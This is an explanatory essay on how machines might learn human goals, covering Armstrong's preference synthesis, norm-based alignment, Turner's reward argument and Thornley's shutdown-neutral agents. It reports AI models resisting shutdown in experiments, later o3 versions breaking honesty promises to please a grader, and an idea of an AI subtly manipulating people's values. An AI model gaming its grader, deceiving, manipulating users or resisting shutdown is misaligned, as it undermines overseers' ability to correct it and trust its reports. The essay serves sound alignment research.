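Someone who specifies a goal needs to choose an interpretation more carefully than someone who only wants to predict a system, because a machine will act on that choice. If an engineer decides that the homeowner really wants 26 degrees, the machine will bring her home to 26 degrees. A person making predictions can use whatever interpretation works and drop it when it stops working.

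The engineer has to learn what people want and get a machine to pursue it. These two jobs are easy to confuse, but the second remains difficult even when everybody agrees on the goal.

### Assembling one person's preferences

Behaviour alone doesn't determine preferences, even for an observer who favours simple explanations, so a machine can learn them only if it is given further assumptions. Armstrong, who co-wrote the proof, published a research agenda in 2019 in which he tried to choose those assumptions deliberately. His aim was a single utility function for one person at roughly one moment. He thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that this approach would lead to a safe AI.

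Stuart Armstrong explains the main assumption in the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). People may lie about what they want, or act against it, but Armstrong takes their preferences at a given moment to be whatever they label as better in their own mental models. Someone planning a trip to the cinema might picture going with a friend and going alone, and judge the first to be better. Armstrong calls this judgement a *partial preference* because it compares situations that differ in one respect, and the mental model behind it leaves out almost everything except the film and perhaps a friend. Each partial preference has a weight representing how strongly the person holds it.

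Armstrong acknowledges that this is a normative assumption, since nothing compels us to define preferences this way. The theorem doesn't rule it out, because the theorem covers only behaviour and mental models are inside the head. Like Sotala's definition, it suggests that the homeowner wants to be warm soon, rather than to have the house at 26 degrees, if being warm soon is what she pictures when she turns the dial. Armstrong's example is a man who wants to date somebody because he thinks it would make him happy and respected. The machine would count happiness and respect as his preferences, and would steer him away from the date if he was deluded about what it would bring.

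The machine then needs many more partial preferences than a person has in mind at any moment. Armstrong would define them by how the person would answer short questions, which he calls *one-step hypotheticals*. The questions have to be short because a long conversation can create the preferences it was supposed to discover. Even a short question might do this. One reader objected that he has no mental model of the choice between tea and coffee until somebody offers it to him, and that the model he then makes up depends on the question's wording.

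Somebody also has to connect the contents of the mental models to the world. Part of the homeowner's brain may represent warmth, but it has no label. The same difficulty came up with Alice's poker program, whose variables we could interpret only because they had names. Armstrong suggests looking for internal variables that predict variables in the world, such as the temperature of the room.

The procedure then extends each partial preference to situations the person has never considered, puts the preferences on a common scale and adds them up according to their weights. *Meta-preferences* are preferences about preferences, such as a wish to be more generous. They can raise or lower these weights, but a weak meta-preference need not override a strong ordinary preference. Some meta-preferences concern how preferences are combined. In *Toy model #6*, Armstrong treats rationality as one way to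 resolve contradictions, and a person may or may not favour using it.

Armstrong wants to construct a utility function, although he doesn't think people have one. His reasons are that a utility function tends to stay the same when an agent modifies itself, and that engineers can move it between agents more easily than other kinds of goal.

### Warm rooms and gas bills

A small example with invented numbers shows how partial preferences are added up. In it, the homeowner is choosing between 17, 18.5 and 20 degrees for winter evenings. When she pictures herself on the sofa, she prefers a warmer room, with a weight of 5. When she pictures the gas bill, she prefers a smaller one, with a weight of 3. The first two rows of the table put these partial preferences on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other rows give the total utility of each temperature under different rules.

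| | 17 degrees | 18.5 degrees | 20 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Low bill | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total with weights 5 and 3 | 3 | **5.5** | 5 |
| Total after a meta-preference (weights 1 and 3) | **3** | 2.3 | 1 |
| Total after penalising unstable answers (weights 4.5 and 1) | 1 | 4.1 | **4.5** |

With the original weights, 18.5 degrees gets the highest score, 5 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.5 = 5.5. Neither partial preference alone would have produced this compromise. Armstrong expects most contradictions to end in a similar compromise, because people's preferences are rarely exact opposites.

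Now suppose she wishes she cared less about her comfort, and this meta-preference has a weight of 4. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong lets a meta-preference reduce the weight of the preferences it counts against, but never below zero. Her weight for comfort falls from 5 to 1, and the best temperature is now 17.

Armstrong also considers penalising uncertainty by subtracting from each weight the standard deviation of the person's answers to different wordings of the question. Suppose the homeowner has no such meta-preference, but her answers about the bill vary a lot (a standard deviation of 2) and her answers about comfort hardly vary (0.5). The weights become 4.5 and 1, and the best temperature is 20.

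So three defensible procedures give the same woman three different temperatures. This wouldn't surprise Armstrong, who is looking for an adequate synthesis, not an ideal one. He says if a small change to the procedure led to a disaster, something would be wrong with the whole approach. That is a sensible standard for heating, where the procedures differ by 3 degrees. It is much harder to apply when people disagree about what counts as a disaster.

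Gaps in a person's preferences cause a different problem. The agent in Armstrong's toy model is a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. It has no preference between a blue egg on the conveyor belt and a blue egg on the floor, so the procedure gives the two categories the same average value. As a result, some positions on the belt get positive value, though common sense suggests that none should. Armstrong notes this oddity, and in his example a meta-preference for caring only about the bins removes it. But a procedure that must turn an incomplete ranking into a complete one has to add comparisons that the person's preferences don't supply, and we can't count on a meta-preference to correct them.

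One might instead ask people to reflect until their values are consistent. Armstrong is wary of this because a set of values can approve of itself and still be far from where the person started. He would rather stay close to the original preferences. But he also notes that people tend to reject any values a machine tells them they have, and he considers letting the AI subtly manipulate them towards the result if we are confident that it is safe. An outside observer would find it very hard to distinguish such an AI from one that had got their preferences wrong.

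### Learning how people interpret each other

Charlie Steiner, who also writes about how machines could learn human values, likes Armstrong's plan more than most but thinks it contains too much design. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* compares it with early work on image recognition. Researchers spent years designing features by hand and reasoning formally about them, but success eventually came from a much larger model with almost no hand-designed features. Armstrong's partial preferences, weights and levels of meta-preference may play the same role in value learning as those hand-designed features did in image recognition.

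Steiner also suspects that most of the plan's difficulty is hidden in its first step. To extract a partial preference, a machine must recover the mental model the person was using, so it must already be good at interpreting people. Meta-preferences are a further worry, because people often describe how to reason about values in ways that would be disastrous for a machine to act on.

Steiner calls the alternative an *artificial intentional stance*. The machine would learn how people model one another and use those methods to work out what they want. On this reading, Dennett's stance is a family of strategies for understanding and dealing with people, not an assumption that everyone is perfectly rational. Training a machine only to predict people wouldn't be enough, because human values are visible at a level of description more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics,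 and a machine with plenty of computing power would predict better by moving to a lower level. Such a machine would resemble Armstrong's superintelligence, which predicts people perfectly without modeling them as we do.

The level at which we describe a preference matters because it affects what happens in new situations. At present, "she wants to be healthy" and "she wants her organs to be in a certain state" lead to much the same medical advice. If technology advanced far enough, a person who wanted to be healthy might be happy to become a cyborg, but a person who wanted to preserve her organs would refuse.

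A commenter replied that people's brains also encode the world differently, yet an honest visitor to a foreign country can learn what people there value. The commenter proposed that a machine list every reasonable generalisation of the answers it has collected, construct cases where these conflict, and ask people about those cases. Steiner answered that people's judgements about remote situations are contradictory and hasty, so a machine that reproduced them faithfully would still fail.

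Language models have since weakened part of this argument. They describe the world largely in human terms because they learned from human writing, and nobody needed a theory of how to make them do so. Steiner had allowed that there might be some way to "cheat" in practice. The worry about remote situations remains, because people have written little about them and what they have written is inconsistent.

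*The AI is the model*, also by Steiner, abandons the separate utility function. Charlie's wish to go to the gym makes sense only in a description of the world that contains Charlie, going and gyms, not as a particular arrangement of atoms. One could perhaps translate such wishes into a utility function over complete histories of the world, but it would be far too big to write down. The machine's planning part would have to keep using the part that interprets people, and training would entangle the two until nobody could extract the values.

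If this is right, Armstrong does not get the portability he wanted, and people lose something they could inspect before switching the machine on. They would have to judge the machine as they judge a new colleague, by watching what it does case by case.

### Norms instead of preferences

Armstrong and Steiner both think a machine should learn what people want, but they disagree about how. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target even for a machine that could learn them perfectly.

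They argue that people construct preferences out of reasons and values, often on the spot, and that the results change over time and with the context. A machine designed to satisfy "the user's preferences" therefore needs a way to choose between this morning's preferences and tonight's. Neither the preferences themselves nor expected utility theory provides one. The theory also permits any consistent aim, even a user's wish to ruin a neighbour.

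Specifying goals becomes harder when several people are involved. Developers often train a model on combined ratings from many people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this hides real disagreement and mixes judgements about whether an answer meets a single norm, such as honesty, with judgements about which answer a rater prefers overall.

They propose that developers should align each system with standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards. A narrow tool would follow the standards of its task, and a general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. This would produce many systems with different norms instead of one system that maximises humanity's combined preferences. Learning a reward function from people's choices would still be reasonable for narrow tasks in which people are willing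 to weigh everything on a single scale.

Suppose the homeowner has moved into a rented flat with a flatmate. Under the usual approach, the controller would estimate how much each of them values each temperature and maximise the total. Under the alternative, the two tenants and the landlord would agree on rules for the controller. It would keep the flat between 18 and 21 degrees when anyone is at home, let either tenant override it for an hour within that range, keep no record of who was in, and warn the landlord if the pipes might freeze. If the homeowner turned the dial to 26, the controller would heat the flat to 21 and display the reason it stopped there. It wouldn't have to determine whether the setting reflected a desire or a mistake.

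A norm is easier to define than a preference in one respect, because people can create a norm by agreeing to it. If the tenants and the landlord agree on a limit of 21 degrees, that is the limit, but no agreement among them could make it true that she wants 26. The people who live with a norm can also read it and object to it, which they can't do with a set of weights inferred from their brains.

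But a machine that had to infer norms by watching people would have the same difficulty as one inferring preferences. On a road where the speed limit is 70 and most drivers do 75, the norm may be 70 and widely broken, or 75 and widely kept. The homeowner's alarm clock posed the same problem, with a goal instead of a rule and weakness instead of lawbreaking. Written norms need interpretation too. "Be honest" and "be tactful" often conflict, and "a good assistant" is about as vague as "what the user wants". A good assistant usually has to work out what the user wants, so the proposal limits the role of preferences without removing them. Somebody also has to decide who negotiates the norms, and those people will argue for what they prefer.

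The proposal replaces one vague concept with another, but the new vagueness is easier to deal with because courts, professional bodies and flatmates have long experience of arguing about what a rule requires. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a research agenda and don't claim to have a decisive argument for any part of it.

### Why a reward need not become a goal

Once an engineer has specified a goal, whether as a utility function or a list of house rules, the usual next step is to write a reward function and train a controller to maximize reward. In 2022, many people who worried about AI assumed that a system trained this way would want reward. The AI researcher Alex Turner objected that this confused what the training process does with what the trained system wants.

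Suppose engineers reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each reward adjusts the robot's network so that whatever led to the reward, such as recognising a crisp packet or moving an arm towards it, becomes more likely. This process doesn't require the robot to represent the reward, let alone want it. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, and they ended up caring about food, sex and children. Selecting a system for high reward also selects it for anything that reliably accompanies high reward. If the target is the only red object in the training environment, a robot that seeks red objects will score as well as one that seeks the target. In one experiment, a program learned to run to the right through the levels of a game instead of collecting the coin that earned the reward.

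Training therefore leaves open which goal a system has learned, and people disagree about how much it leaves open. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses a model by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar in which a system is equally likely to learn any reward function that gives the best performance in training. Suppose the system can shut down in a situation it has never met, and shutting down is best on some reward function. Swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for a state that the system can keep returning to gives another reward function. On that one, shutting down is no longer best if the system cares enough about the future. Each such state allows another swap, so the share of reward functions that favour shutdown shrinks towards zero as the number of these states grows.

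Thorstad finds the assumption of equal likelihood implausible. A person who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes won't steal an unattended albino snake either, even if they have never seen one. Modern systems also learn general concepts and apply them to new cases. This seems right, so we can learn little about real models by counting reward functions. But the objection doesn't establish which concepts a model will generalise from, and one candidate is worrying.

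Unlike Turner's rubbish robot, a language model has read about reinforcement learning before being trained with it. Turner has since acknowledged that this makes a desire for reward more likely, because the model can already have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. A model can also know about the *grader*, the automated process that scores its outputs, and try to get high scores from it. But as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, such a model behaves identically to one that does what its developers intended.

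In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and textbooks. Stating the grader's wishes in the prompt might not have worked, since a capable model may suspect a test. One copy's documents described a grader that favours one style of code and users who favour another. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If the first copy uses the style its grader favours in 70 per cent of its programs, and the second copy uses that same style in 30 per cent, the gap of 40 points measures how far the model follows the grader's preferences over the users'. The documents must describe a conflict between grader and users, because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users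 want the same thing.

They first checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the correct party every time. They then applied it to successive versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the later versions favored the grader more, while their choices between the other parties changed comparatively little.

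In another test, the model had explicitly promised to be honest, but it could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The table gives the percentage of runs in which it broke the promise.

| | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of o3 | 40 | 24 |
| Later version of o3 | 87 | 9 |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 points to 78. The 9 per cent suggests that the later version was honest mainly when it believed honesty would score well.

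These results support half of Turner's argument. Reward isn't a system's goal by definition, because the same training run had earlier produced a version that was much less sensitive to the grader. But the results make it harder to be confident that reward won't become an important goal later. Turner's prediction was about systems that would choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. The results don't quite test this, because in the honesty test the reward came with completing the task. In one transcript that comes closer, a user asked for an odd number, but the model found data showing that a grader rewarded even ones and chose to satisfy the grader. Højmark and colleagues say they hand-picked such transcripts, so we can't tell how common this behavior is.

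The method is useful for other questions too. Because the researchers set the model's beliefs themselves, the change in its behaviour is much better evidence of its goals than its choices alone would be. The method depends on how well they control those beliefs, and in some environments the models seldom recalled what they had learned. It also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that values it as a means to something else.

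A correct reward function is therefore not enough. Adding more varied training examples, the standard remedy when a system learns the wrong lesson, may not help either, because a system that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will get full marks on the new examples too.

### Preferences as a design requirement

So far, the formal definitions have served as descriptions, and most of their problems came from the things they were supposed to describe. Thornley instead uses them to design agents. Descriptive decision theory studies how agents behave, and normative decision theory studies how rational agents behave. *Constructive decision theory*, which Thornley presents as a lesser-known third branch, studies how we want artificial agents to behave and how we can build agents that behave that way.

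The main example is the *shutdown problem*, which is to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. One could try to train an agent to want whatever we want, or at least to be averse to resisting shutdown, but both conditions depend on complicated human preferences. For example, an assistant that avoids shutdown by manipulating its user counts as resisting, while one that avoids it by doing good work doesn't. Thornley (2025) therefore looks for simple conditions that can serve as a further safeguard if these attempts fail.

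Complete preferences make it hard to keep an agent from interfering with its shutdown button. Suppose a coin-collecting agent with complete preferences is exactly indifferent between a short run with 10 coins, which ends when the button is pressed, and a long run with 20. If we add one coin to the long run, the agent will prefer that run and have a reason to stop anybody from pressing the button. If we add the coin to the short run instead, the agent will have a reason to press the button itself. It has no reason to interfere only when the two runs are exactly tied, which is rare.

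Thornley proposes that we train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, a condition abbreviated as POST. Such an agent prefers 12 coins to 10 in a short run, and 25 to 20 in a long one. It has no preference between a short run and a long one, however many coins each yields. This is a preferential gap like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, except that no improvement is big enough to close it. People dispute whether a rational agent can have such gaps, but for this proposal it matters only whether we can build an agent that has them.

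In this proposal, an agent "prefers" X to Y if it would reliably choose X, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y. Lacking a preference about shutdown needn't make the agent resist it half the time. To see why, suppose there is an even chance that somebody will press the shutdown button, and that the agent can spend one coin to cut that chance to 10 per cent.

- If it leaves the button alone, it gets 10 coins in a short run or 20 in a long one. The average is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15.
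- If it interferes, it gets 9 coins in a short run or 19 in a long one. The average is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 19 = 18.

An agent that maximises the average number of coins will interfere. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, leads to an agent that ignores the probabilities of the different lengths. This agent compares short runs only with short runs and long runs only with long runs. Interfering would get it 9 coins instead of 10 in a short run and 19 instead of 20 in a long one, so it leaves the button alone, even if it wants coins for some terrible purpose. The argument requires that interfering leaves the agent with fewer coins in runs of the same length, which it usually will because it takes time and effort.

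Training such an agent takes an unusual reward function. Engineers put the agent through the same environment repeatedly and lower its reward when it keeps choosing runs of the same length, while making sure that it can't remember which lengths it chose before. The best it can do is to choose at random. Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way in small grids where they collect coins and can press a button to make the game longer. They measured neutrality by

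−Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length),

which is 1 for an agent that chooses evenly between two lengths and 0.47 for one that picks the same length nine times out of ten. The agents came close to the maximum, and also collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length.

Thorstad is not convinced that the benefits of this neutrality outweigh its drawbacks. Suppose a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects two coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, even if the longer game offers a thousand coins. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a person who reasons that they will either go to jail for tax evasion or not, and that either way they will be better off having kept the money.

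The objection is weaker when the button postpones a shutdown that people want, because the agent is then supposed to give up those coins. It has more force when an agent should keep itself going. A cleaning robot, for example, has to spend time recharging, but if it compares runs of each length separately, recharging counts only as lost cleaning time. Designers could perhaps avoid this by counting only shutdowns that people order.

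Thorstad also doubts that the original problem is as hard as it looks. One of Thornley's theorems shows that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects from staying on to what it expects from being shut down will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed. Thorstad objects that this describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. A dog with something disgusting in its mouth would rather eat it, but drops it when its owner says so. An agent can also infer from a request that something may be badly wrong, and if it cares what people want, it has a reason to comply. This is a good reply if the agent does care, but the POST proposal is for the case in which we tried to make it care and failed.

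Existing evidence doesn't settle how likely that is. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models maths problems and warned them partway through that the next request would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Telling them to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5, 2 per cent for o3 and 72 per cent for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. This looks more like confusion about conflicting instructions than a wish to survive, though none of the models had much to gain by carrying on.

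### What a formal definition can still do

If Armstrong is right that preferences are an interpretation, there is no fact about whether a neutral agent "really" doesn't care when it is shut down. But engineers can still test whether it chooses at random between short and long runs by counting its choices. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't prevent them from requiring this behavior, because the requirement applies to the agent's policy itself, and nobody has to split that policy into a goal and a degree of rationality.

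Observers still matter, however, because somebody has to decide what counts as a run and when it ends. If a program copies itself to another server just before an operator turns it off, has its run finished? An agent could be neutral on one answer and very determined on the other. We can also count choices only in the situations we test, and a model that had learned to please its grader might choose at random because it believed the grader rewards this. Researchers could check for this using the method that Højmark and colleagues used on o3, giving two copies of an agent opposite beliefs about whether the grader rewards long runs and seeing whether both stay neutral.

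### Where the human judgement enters

All of these approaches rely on human judgement that observation cannot replace. They differ in what people have to judge and when.

| Approach | What people have to judge | When |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's synthesis | Where preferences are, what the symbols in a person's head refer to, and how to combine conflicting preferences | Mostly before the machine starts learning |
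| Steiner's artificial intentional stance | Which human ways of interpreting people the machine should match, and whether it has matched them | During training and testing |
| Role-based norms | Who has a stake, what they can agree on, and whether a particular act complies | Before the system is in use, and whenever somebody complains |
| Training on a reward | Which behaviour deserves reward, and whether the system has learned the intended goal | When writing the reward function and again after training |
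| Thornley's POST condition | What counts as shutdown and as the length of a run | When writing the condition |

Early judgements are easier to write down and criticise, but they have to cover situations that nobody has thought of. Armstrong's plan depends most heavily on these judgements. If the rule for combining weights is bad, it will affect every preference the person has, and the machine may be very good at acting on the result. Role-based norms let people correct mistakes as they come up, which is valuable for a heating controller but much less so for a system that could do irreversible harm before anyone complained.

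The POST condition requires the least judgement, but it implies nothing about what an agent should do while it is running, so the goal has to come from one of the other approaches. The flatmates could combine several approaches by agreeing on house rules, rewarding the controller for keeping to them, and training it to be neutral about when they switch it off. They would still have to find out whether it keeps to the rules when it believes nobody is grading it.
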